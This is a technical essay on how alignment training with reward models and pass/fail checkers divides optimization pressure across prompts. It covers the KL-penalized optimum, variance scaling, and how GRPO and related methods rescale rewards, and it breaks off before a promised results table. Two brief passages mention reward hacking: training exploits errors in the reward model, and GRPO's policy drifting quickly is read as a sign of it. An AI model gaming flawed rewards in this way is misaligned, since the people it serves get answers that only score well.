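# Should alignment pressure vary with how much room each prompt leaves for improvement?

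## How training decides how hard to push on each prompt

Alignment training adjusts a large language model that can already follow instructions so that its answers better suit its users. The model writes one or more answers to a prompt, such as a question or an algebra problem, and a scoring rule gives each answer a number called its reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. After training on thousands of prompts, the model answers some almost as it did before, while on others it gives answers that were once rare.

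Much of the unevenness comes from how widely the rewards for each prompt vary. The more they vary, the more ordinary training changes the model. Developers can alter this by rescaling the rewards for each prompt, as several popular algorithms do. Deciding whether pressure should depend on each prompt's room for improvement means judging these rescalings, which requires knowing what happens without them.

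Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, π, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the same model before this stage of training.

### Where rewards come from

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers collect comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is practical because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other, so it may still be incorrect. Some early projects let annotators grade their preference on an eight-point scale, but reduced the grades to a win or loss before training.

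A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead gives a response a 73 percent chance, a two-point lead 88 percent, and a 4.6-point lead 99 percent. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

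The formula uses only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding any number C(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so preference data can never determine C(x). A typical reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the model handles the first prompt better. Differences within a prompt do measure the strength of the preference, meaning how consistently people would choose one answer over the other.

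Bradley–Terry rewards reflect the strength of a preference only in the sense of how consistently people choose one answer over another. If every annotator prefers the version without a typo, the difference in reward is large, even if nobody cares much about the typo. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) object on these grounds that Bradley–Terry training captures which answer people prefer but not by how much, and they suggest building the size of the preference into the feedback. This matters for how training shares pressure among prompts, because a wide spread of Bradley–Terry rewards shows that people can reliably tell the model's answers apart, but not necessarily that the better ones are much more useful.

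Developers often train on mathematics and programming without a reward model. An automatic checker compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, its success rate, the rewards on that prompt have mean p and variance p(1 − p). The rewards are on the same scale for every prompt, since 0 always means "incorrect" and 1 always means "correct".

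### The objective and its solution

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that maximizes it without restraint can drift into repetition, sudden changes of language or plain nonsense. The standard restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy on a prompt:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

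With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, a policy that produces only the best tenth of what the reference policy would have produced, in the same relative proportions, is log 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the reference policy.

The full objective is to choose the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, so a smaller β lets the policy move farther to increase reward.

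This problem has an exact solution. Fix a prompt, let Z(x) be the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the reference policy's answers, and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting this definition turns the objective for the prompt into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β: π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β). Lambert derives the formula this way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one.

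The factor Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) explain in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that many training methods use this cancellation because Z(x) is so hard to estimate. If one answer's reward is d points higher, the reweighting multiplies its odds against the other by exp(d/β). In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer would beat a fixed benchmark answer 99 percent of the time and another would beat it 99.9 percent of the time. Their rewards differ by 2.3 points, so with β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the second by ten, although a reader might hardly notice the improvement.

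The derivation held the prompt fixed, which is valid when the model can set its answers to each prompt independently. The objective is an average of terms, one per prompt, and the term for prompt x depends only on the distribution π(·|x). Under this condition, the best overall policy is therefore the best policy on each prompt, and the rewards on one prompt don't affect the answers to another. A "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every answer to every prompt, meets the condition exactly. Real language models don't, because all prompts share the same network, so training on one algebra problem changes the answers to others.

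Real algorithms also stop short of the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the largest possible gain in reward at each level of KL and compared it with the gains from two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on summarization with a one-billion-parameter model and on safety with a seven-billion-parameter one. Even after an extensive search over settings, both algorithms gained much less reward than the maximum. The formula for π* therefore describes the optimum of the objective, and an actual training run may end some distance from it.

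### How raw rewards share out the pressure

The solution makes it possible to calculate how far the policy should move on each prompt. Taking logarithms gives log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z, and averaging over the answers of π* gives

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = E_{π*}[r]/β − log Z.

The right-hand side depends only on β and the distribution of the reference policy's rewards on that prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the same expression to estimate the KL before training, by sampling a thousand or more answers per prompt.

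A series expansion brings out the main influence. Write μ for the mean reward of the reference policy's answers and σ² for their variance. Then

log Z ≈ μ/β + σ²/(2β²), and E_{π*}[r] ≈ μ + σ²/β.

Dividing the second by β and subtracting the first cancels the mean, and what is left is

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≈ σ²/(2β²) = Var(r)/(2β²).

The formula is exact if the rewards are Gaussian (bell-shaped). Otherwise, the next term in the series depends on skewness, meaning whether the rewards have a longer tail above or below the mean. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the same leading term for the KL in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the optimum. The two KLs are equal for Gaussian rewards and otherwise begin to differ at the skewness term.

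When rewards are Gaussian and β = 1, the optimal policy moves further from the reference policy on prompts whose answers vary more in reward. Prompt A might ask for corrected punctuation in one sentence. The reference policy's answers are much alike, and their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. Prompt B might ask for a week of meals for someone with diabetes. Some answers are careful and others careless, and the standard deviation is 2.0. The optimal policy moves 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats on A and 2.0²/2 = 2 nats on B, sixteen times as much. By the earlier yardstick, this is equivalent to discarding the worst 12 percent of the reference policy's answers on A and all but the best 14 percent on B. The mean reward rises by σ²/β, which is 0.25 on A and 4 on B. An average answer from the new policy would rank at the 69th percentile of the old answers on A and at the 98th on B.

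No choice of β evens this out. Doubling β cuts both movements to a quarter and leaves the ratio at sixteen. The common practice of adjusting β during training to keep the KL near a target, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes, doesn't help either, because it controls only the total movement and doesn't change each prompt's share. In a training set with equal numbers of prompts like A and like B, the B prompts account for 94 percent of the movement at any β. A developer who uses a single global β is therefore already applying unequal pressure, even if they have never considered the question.

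There is a case for moving further on some prompts than on others. With Gaussian rewards, k nats of movement can add at most σ√(2k) to the mean reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves an upper bound of this square-root form for any rewards whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian ones. Each further nat adds less than the one before, and the objective subtracts β per nat, so more movement improves the objective until the marginal gain σ/√(2k) falls to β. Solving for k gives σ²/(2β²) again. A single β thus equalizes the marginal gain across all prompts, and any other division of the same total movement would produce less reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present an exact result, in which the gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, as a refutation of the square-root rule, but the two agree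 in the Gaussian case. On prompt B the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, and 2.0 × √(2 × 2) is also 4.

The efficiency argument assumes that a point of reward is worth the same on every prompt. This nearly holds for checker rewards if all the problems matter equally. It holds for Bradley–Terry rewards only if equally consistent preferences are equally valuable on every prompt, which the typing error example makes doubtful. Errors in the reward model weaken the assumption further. An error that spreads out the rewards on a prompt increases the training pressure there just as a real difference in quality does, which can lead to reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward.

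Anyone who rejects the assumption can rescale the rewards on each prompt. Multiplying every reward on a prompt by c multiplies their variance by c² and has exactly the same effect on the solution as replacing β with β/c on that prompt alone. Halving the rewards on B and doubling those on A would give both prompts a standard deviation of 1 and a movement of half a nat.

### Subtracting the mean changes nothing at the optimum

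Rescaling is easy to confuse with centring, which subtracts each prompt's mean reward from all the rewards on that prompt and does not change the solution. Subtracting a constant c(x) multiplies every weight exp(r/β) by exp(−c(x)/β). Z(x) is multiplied by the same factor, so the factor cancels. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) reports the same invariance for several objectives that learn from another policy's samples. For the same reason, the undetermined C(x) in the Bradley–Terry model is harmless, at least when the objective uses the raw rewards. Wang and colleagues warn that C(x) becomes a problem again under any nonlinear transformation of the rewards.

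The reason for centring lies in the way training searches for the optimum. The usual method, the policy gradient, samples answers from the current policy and changes the network's parameters θ in the direction

E_{y∼π_θ}[ A(x, y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) ].

The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction that makes answer y more likely. The advantage A(x, y) is a signed weight that determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of that answer, and how strongly. The simplest advantage is the raw reward. Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, so ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) averages to zero over the policy's own answers, and multiplying it by b(x) keeps that average at zero.

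The baseline reduces the noise in training. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers, with rewards 100 and 101. With raw rewards, training strongly raises the probability of whichever answer it samples, and the small preference for the better one emerges only over many samples. With the mean subtracted, the weights are −0.5 and +0.5, so each sample pushes the model toward the better answer.

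In practice, developers estimate the mean reward from a group of K answers to the same prompt. One method compares each answer with the average of the other K − 1, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Subtracting the average of the whole group gives the same advantages multiplied by (K − 1)/K. With sixteen answers per prompt, this shrinks the advantages by about 6 percent on every prompt, so it doesn't change how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which does change the relative weights.

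### Room for improvement has more than one measure

The instruction "more pressure where there is more room" is definite for prompts like A and B, because B has more room whether we measure it by the spread of the rewards or by the distance from the average to the best. Their Gaussian rewards have no maximum, but the best of 64 sampled answers, about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, can serve as a practical ceiling. That ceiling is 1.2 points above the mean on A and 4.7 points above it on B.

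With 0/1 rewards, the two measures of room can give very different results. A hard prompt with p = 0.01 has an average reward 0.99 short of perfect, while an easy prompt with p = 0.99 is only 0.01 short, so the hard prompt has 99 times as much room by distance. But both have the same standard deviation, √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1, so they have equal room by spread. A mid-difficulty prompt with p = 0.5 has about five times as much spread as either.

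For large β, pressure increases with the spread of rewards, as in the variance formula. For small β, the formula can be badly wrong, because 0/1 rewards are not Gaussian. At the exact optimum for these rewards, training has multiplied the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every prompt. The table shows the resulting movement.

| Success rate before training | Distance to perfect score | Standard deviation | KL by the variance formula, β = 1 | Exact KL, β = 1 | Exact KL, β = 0.1 |
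|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 4.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

At β = 1 the mid-difficulty prompt moves most, as the formula predicts, though the hard prompt moves nearly four times as far as the easy one despite their equal variance. At β = 0.1 the hard prompt moves most. The multiplier on the odds is now about 22,000, which raises the hard prompt's success rate from 1 percent to 99.6 percent, a move of 4.56 nats. The mid-difficulty prompt cannot move further than log 2, or 0.69 nats, because at that point every answer is correct. The variance formula predicts 12.5. Bae and colleagues give p(1 − p)/(2β²) as a lower bound on the KL in the direction they use, but it is only an approximation. At p = 0.5, the true value is 0.120 for β = 1, below the stated bound of 0.125, and 4.3 for β = 0.1,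 where the stated bound is 12.5.

The distance to a perfect score also has a weakness, because the policy may be unable to close it. If the reference policy never solves a problem, the distance is 1, the spread is zero, and the optimum is the same as the reference policy, since reweighting cannot create answers that the reference policy never produces. A language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability, so a true zero is rare, but the practical result is similar. Multiplying a success rate of one in a billion by 22,000 raises it only to about one in 45,000.

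### Pressure has two measures as well

The KL at the optimum measures how far the policy would end up from the reference model on each prompt. It can rank prompts differently from the gradient, which measures how strongly training pushes at a given moment.

Suppose prompts A and B have the same possible answers with the same probabilities, but B's rewards are four times A's. At the start of training, the policy gradient is then four times as large on B, while the optimum is sixteen times as far away in KL. These ratios are consistent because the KL of a small step grows with the square of its length. In general, the size of the gradient on a prompt cannot exceed the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by a typical size of ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x), so the gradient is small when the rewards vary little.

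*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a set amount. The bound scales with the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold, however accurately the reward model ranks the answers. In the paper's tabular setting, training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but scores all the likely answers nearly alike can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. In experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, training on a learned reward with more variance could outperform training on the true reward.

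On hard prompts, the two measures of pressure can give opposite results. Take a simple policy with one adjustable number per prompt, the log-odds of a correct answer. The gradient of the success rate is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. With β = 0.1, the hard prompt has much further to go than the even one, 4.56 nats against 0.69, but its initial push is 25 times weaker. Sampling can remove even that push. A group of sixteen answers to the hard prompt contains no correct answer 85 percent of the time, in which case the rewards are all equal and the centred advantages are zero.

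Bae and colleagues tested whether it helps to concentrate training on problems where the gradient is strong. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, sampling sixteen answers to each problem and keeping only problems with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7. The model averaged 30.1 percent on five benchmarks with this filter and 26.3 percent without it; a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 41.8 percent with it and 39.6 percent without. The gains are modest, and some of the benchmarks are small (scores on AIME, a competition test, change in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests thirty problems). Removing only the easy problems or only the hard ones gave averages slightly below plain GRPO, which the variance argument does not explain. The experiment supports using limited training time where the gradient is strong, but it does not settle what policy training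 should ultimately produce.

Lambert notes that many developers who train models to reason with checker rewards have switched off the KL penalty, which means β = 0. The objective then has no penalty that could outweigh the reward from moving the model further on a prompt, so how training divides pressure among prompts depends on the gradient weights and on when the developers end the run.

Whether pressure should vary with room for improvement therefore depends on what the two terms mean. Room can mean the spread of the rewards or the distance to the best attainable one, and pressure can mean the KL at the optimum or the weight in the gradient. With raw rewards and a single β, the gradient scales with the spread and, for roughly Gaussian rewards, the KL scales with its square. A developer can keep that arrangement, change it so that A and B move equally far, or put more pressure on the prompt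 that the model gets right once in a hundred attempts.

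## Dividing by each prompt's spread (z-scores and group-relative advantages)

With raw rewards, the optimal policy moves sixteen times as far on the meal plan (prompt B) as on the punctuation exercise (prompt A). The most common way to shrink that gap is to z-score the rewards, which means subtracting each prompt's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 to train a model on mathematics, does this at every training step, using answers just sampled from the current policy.

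### A group of eight answers

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to an algebra problem and a checker finds two of them correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Subtracting it leaves +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each incorrect one. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) gets its answer's advantage. GRPO's clipping, which limits how much one batch can change a token's probability, and its optional KL penalty don't change the advantages.

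The combined push on the prompt has a simple formula, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove for 0/1 rewards. If k of G answers are correct, the group's standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Each correct answer has advantage (1 − k/G)/σ and each incorrect one −(k/G)/σ. Write s₊ for the average of ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) over the correct answers and s₋ for its average over the incorrect ones. The update for the prompt is then

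(1/G) · Σ A_i ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i|x) = (k(G − k)/(G²σ)) · (s₊ − s₋) = σ · (s₊ − s₋),

because k(G − k)/G² equals σ². If training only centres the rewards, the same sum comes to σ² · (s₊ − s₋). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore turns σ² into σ, and the push still depends on the spread.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of an incorrect answer | Push with division (σ) | Push without division (σ²) |
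|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A unanimous group contributes nothing, with or without the division.

### Which prompts gain weight

Published descriptions of GRPO seem to disagree about which prompts it emphasizes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a group split seven to one has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the advantages and emphasizes prompts whose answers are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) lists GRPO among the algorithms that concentrate on prompts of intermediate difficulty. Both descriptions fit the table,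 where the lone correct answer in a group of eight has the largest advantage, 2.65, but the evenly split group has the largest total push.

With pass/fail rewards and a very large group, centring the rewards moves the parameters along ∇p, the gradient of the prompt's success rate p. GRPO also divides by the rewards' standard deviation, so it moves the parameters along ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). This gives each unit of improvement in the success rate a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) instead of 1. The weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95.

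But ∇p is small on very easy and very hard prompts. In the simple policy with one adjustable log-odds per prompt, it equals p(1 − p). Multiplying by the weight gives a total gradient of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.22 at p = 0.05 and 0.50 at p = 0.5. Without the division, the gradients are 0.05 and 0.25. The mid-difficulty prompt gets the larger gradient either way, but dividing reduces the ratio from 5.3 to 2.3. When people call GRPO biased toward extreme prompts, they are comparing it with training on the plain success rate, which gives those prompts even smaller gradients relative to mid-difficulty ones.

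Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, identify the objective that GRPO climbs when rewards are 0 or 1. It is the function of p whose slope is the weight above:

h(p) = 2 · arcsin √p, since dh/dp = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

On this scale, raising a prompt's success rate from 1 to 11 percent is worth 0.48, the same as raising it from 89 to 99 percent. Raising it from 45 to 55 percent is worth 0.20. The division therefore does not specifically favor hard problems, because it gives the same weight to the last improvements on a nearly solved problem as to the first ones on a nearly hopeless one.

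Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this objective to the plain success rate. On a single prompt, both objectives rank policies in the same order. A policy flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would also maximize both. The choice can matter only when something prevents that, such as a KL penalty, a shared network that must trade performance on one prompt against another, or a training run that ends early. At least one of these usually applies in practice, so the fact that a perfect policy maximizes both objectives doesn't show which one to use.

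The small groups used in real training weaken the reweighting considerably. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, point out that a mixed group of eight answers has between one and seven correct, so 1/σ always lies between 2.0 and 3.0. This factor can therefore differ by at most 1.5 times between two mixed groups, however extreme the prompts' true success rates. Averaged over all possible groups, including the unanimous ones, the effective weight is about 2.5 at p = 0.05 and 1.9 at p = 0.5, much closer together than the 4.6 and 2 of the large-group formula.

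Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, each of which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, had attempted 64 times. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10 percent or above 90 percent would receive 24.7 percent of the total gradient under GRPO and 13.9 percent without the division. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0 and 14.3 percent. The simulated policy had one parameter for each of 6,000 prompts, so prompts could not interfere with one another. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts was 99 percent with division and 88 percent without. Part of the difference may come from larger steps overall, since σ exceeds σ² on every mixed group.

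### Rewards with more than two values

The arcsine objective exists because, with 0/1 rewards, the mean p determines the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Heckel and colleagues note that other rewards have no corresponding objective.

For a prompt with mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, GRPO moves along ∇μ/σ, which is not in general the gradient of any function of the policy. If it were the gradient of some function F, then F would rise by Δμ/σ whenever the mean rose by a small amount Δμ, and it would return to its old value whenever the policy did. Suppose a prompt's answers can earn 0, 0.5 or 1, and the policy starts with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.2. Raising the mean to 0.55 while holding the spread at 0.2 adds 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 to F. Widening the spread to 0.4 at the same mean, by replacing some of the 0.5 answers with 0s and 1s, leaves F unchanged. Lowering the mean back to 0.45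 at this wider spread subtracts 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Narrowing the spread to 0.2 at that mean leaves F unchanged again and restores the original policy, but F is now 0.25 higher than at the start, so no such F can exist. With 0/1 rewards this loop is impossible, because the spread cannot change while the mean stays fixed.

Each GRPO step on a prompt still points in a direction that raises that prompt's mean reward. But how much a gain on one prompt counts relative to a gain on another is no longer fixed, because it depends on each prompt's spread when the gain occurs, and therefore on the path training takes.

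A developer can avoid this by computing the mean and standard deviation once, from the reference policy's answers, and keeping them fixed. The z-score is then an ordinary reward, and the exponential reweighting formula gives the exact optimum.

### Equal movement for Gaussian rewards, unequal movement for skewed ones

Fixed z-scores have a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt. Using them gives the same optimum as keeping the raw rewards and replacing β with βσ on each prompt. If the rewards are Gaussian, the KL at the optimum is 1/(2β²) on every prompt. At β = 1, the policy moves 0.5 nats on both prompts A and B, compared with 0.125 nats on A and 2 nats on B under raw rewards. On both prompts, an average answer from the new policy would rank at the 84th percentile of the old policy's answers.

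Equal movement is inefficient if a point of reward is worth the same on every prompt. Moving half a nat on each prompt raises the mean reward by 0.5 on A and 2.0 on B, a total of 2.5 points. Using raw rewards, with β chosen to give the same total movement of one nat, would add 2.9 points, almost all on B. Z-scoring therefore gives up about 14 percent of the possible gain in this example. But if a standard deviation of improvement is worth the same on both prompts, equal movement is the most efficient division. That assumption may be reasonable when the scale of a reward model's scores varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to usefulness.

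With 0/1 rewards, z-scoring equalizes the variance across prompts, but they still move by very different amounts. The table compares raw rewards, fixed z-scores and the recomputed scale that GRPO uses, all at β = 1. The last column replaces the average reward with the arcsine objective for very large groups.

| Success rate before training | z-score of a correct answer | z-score of an incorrect answer | KL, raw rewards | KL, fixed z-scores | KL, recomputed scale |
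|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +9.95 | −0.10 | 0.010 | 4.56 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | +0.10 | −9.95 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The variance formula gives 0.5 nats for every row under fixed z-scores, which is wrong because the formula leaves out skewness. On the hard prompt, the rare correct answer sits almost ten standard deviations above the mean, and the optimal policy multiplies its odds by about 23,000. The easy prompt has the same gap between correct and incorrect answers, and so the same multiplier, but only 1 percent of its answers are wrong, and removing all of them takes only 0.01 nats.

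Recomputing the scale during training greatly changes the outcome on the hard prompt. As the policy starts to solve the problem, the standard deviation grows, and the same correct answer earns a smaller advantage. With β = 1, the KL penalty balances this shrinking push when the success rate reaches about 15 percent, after the policy has moved 0.27 nats. The mid-difficulty prompt continues until every answer is correct, so it moves further than the hard one, whereas with fixed z-scores it moves much less. When β is below about 0.4, the penalty no longer stops the hard prompt, which can also reach a success rate of 1. Whether z-scoring moves the policy far from the reference on hard prompts therefore depends on β and on when training measures the spread.

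### Taking the scale from somewhere else

Several widely used methods keep the centring but change or drop the division. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other answers in the group as its baseline, and Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", uses the mean of the whole group. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, RLOO's advantages are +0.86 and −0.29, and Dr. GRPO's are +0.75 and −0.25. RLOO's advantages are larger by the same factor on every prompt, so the two methods distribute pressure across prompts in the same way. Dr. GRPO also corrects for length. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so a longer wrong answer can receive a smaller penalty per token, as *What Broke & Why* explains. Many comparisons of GRPO with Dr. GRPO therefore test the length correction and the missing division together.

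REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its standard deviation from the whole batch, which may contain a thousand or more answers. The version for general chat samples one answer per prompt and subtracts the batch mean from the rewards. The version for harder tasks samples a group of answers, subtracts the prompt's own mean, and then divides by the batch's standard deviation. Because every prompt in the batch has the same divisor, the raw rewards still determine the relative pressure on different prompts. This division may not even change the size of the training steps. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show that AdamW, the usual optimizer for these models, cancels a constant rescaling of the rewards almost exactly if there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, the scale matters because it sets the strength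 of the reward relative to β.

Hu and colleagues object to per-prompt division partly because it biases the gradient estimate. It does if the goal is the average raw reward. For 0/1 rewards, however, Davis and Recht calculate that the average update is the exact gradient of a different objective, even for small groups, so the objection amounts to preferring the raw success rate. Hu and colleagues also warn that advantages explode when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. The advantages themselves are bounded, since no z-score in a group of eight can exceed √7 (about 2.65), but the factor that magnifies small differences grows without limit. Rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1, which is dangerous when the difference is only noise in the reward model.

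Hu and colleagues' experiments favour the batch-wide scale on several reasoning tasks. On logic puzzles, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7, with the lead coming from the harder puzzles. After training on only 30 competition problems, GRPO solved 95 percent of them but none of a new set on the first try, while REINFORCE++ solved 71 percent of the training problems and 2.5 percent of the new ones. When a seven-billion-parameter model used Python to solve mathematics problems, REINFORCE++ averaged 24.1 and GRPO 22.6, but that version of REINFORCE++ also estimated the KL penalty differently. On a chat benchmark, the single-answer version of REINFORCE++ scored 46.7, GRPO 46.8 and RLOO 44.6. GRPO's policy moved away from the reference more quickly in the chat experiment, which Hu and colleagues read as a sign of reward hacking.

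Durian, a method for models that reason about images, measures the spread of rewards over classes of similar prompts rather than over a single prompt or the whole batch. In *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) sort the prompts in a batch by the visual complexity of the image and, separately, by the model's confidence in its own answers. Under each sorting, they subtract each prompt's own mean reward and divide by the standard deviation of all rewards in its class. The final advantage is a weighted sum of these two results and GRPO's original advantage. In the two pooled terms, a nearly unanimous group no longer gets a large multiplier merely because its own spread is small. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 11.3 percent on five benchmarks after training on 2,100 geometry problems. The paper's lay summary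 describes this as an improvement to an existing open model. If so, the figure includes the benefit of reinforcement learning itself, and the share due to the new scale could be much smaller.

When a model is trained on several rewards, z-scoring their sum can hide how much the answers to a prompt differ. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. GRPO adds the points before z-scoring. If one of two answers scores 0 and the other 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (this version computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G). If the scores are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better answer is now better on both rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) z-scores each reward separately and adds the results, so the second pair gets −1.41 and +1.41. It then rescales all the advantages by the batch's standard deviation.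 A prompt whose answers differ in both correctness and format can therefore get larger advantages than one whose answers differ only in format.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with five runs of each method. GDPO averaged 32.8 percent accuracy and 80.7 percent correct format, and GRPO averaged 30.2 and 76.3 percent. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, accuracy was 29.3 percent and the share of correctly formatted answers fell to zero. The scoring probably contributed, because correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores only from 0 to 1. When all the answers to a prompt tie on correctness, division enlarges a difference in format to a full-sized advantage. Without division, that difference stays small beside the correctness differences on other prompts. This is the clearest case here of per-prompt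 division helping a model meet a goal that it would have missed with raw rewards.

GDPO's benefit over GRPO varied. With a limit on answer length, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 percent on AIME after GDPO and 23.1 percent after GRPO. It had scored 29.8 percent before training, when over 90 percent of its answers exceeded the limit. On MATH, an easier set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.9 percent after GDPO and 94.1 percent after GRPO.

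### Why dividing can speed up training

Razin and colleagues prove a time bound that grows as reward variance falls, which gives one reason to divide by the standard deviation. They show that when the variance is low, the objective's gradient and higher derivatives are both small, so training cannot quickly leave the flat region. Dividing by a small standard deviation steepens the objective on such a prompt. Razin and colleagues also prove that the same reward model can separate one language model's likely answers well and another's hardly at all. A scale chosen in advance may therefore suit one policy and fail another, which favours measuring the spread on the current policy's answers, as GRPO does. But the time bound depends on the average variance over all the training prompts. A larger common scale would raise that average too, so the theorem doesn't show that each prompt needs its own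 scale.

Ge and colleagues offer a more specific argument based on curvature, the rate at which the slope of the objective changes. A long step can overshoot where the curvature is high, so a standard rule makes the step size inversely proportional to the curvature. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times the variance, p(1 − p). This bound applies at a single point, but a safe step needs a bound that holds along its whole length. Over a neighbourhood large enough to contain the step, their bound is proportional to the standard deviation. Dividing the gradient by the standard deviation, rather than by the variance as the single-point bound alone would suggest, therefore gives each prompt a step suited to its own curvature.

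The proof assumes that each problem has exactly one correct answer, training uses exact gradients, and a simple policy computes its log-odds from fixed features. The main comparison also assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others. Under these conditions, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than training without the division whenever the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and steps, is below 0.4. Since the maximum is 0.5, most training runs would meet this condition. But this only compares two upper bounds, and in the experiments the condition already held during an early phase when the methods performed alike.

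The measurements moderately support the argument. Ge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between reward variance and an estimate of curvature when they measured both at the same point in training, and no correlation when they measured them at different points. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with three runs per method. The table shows the final accuracy in percent.

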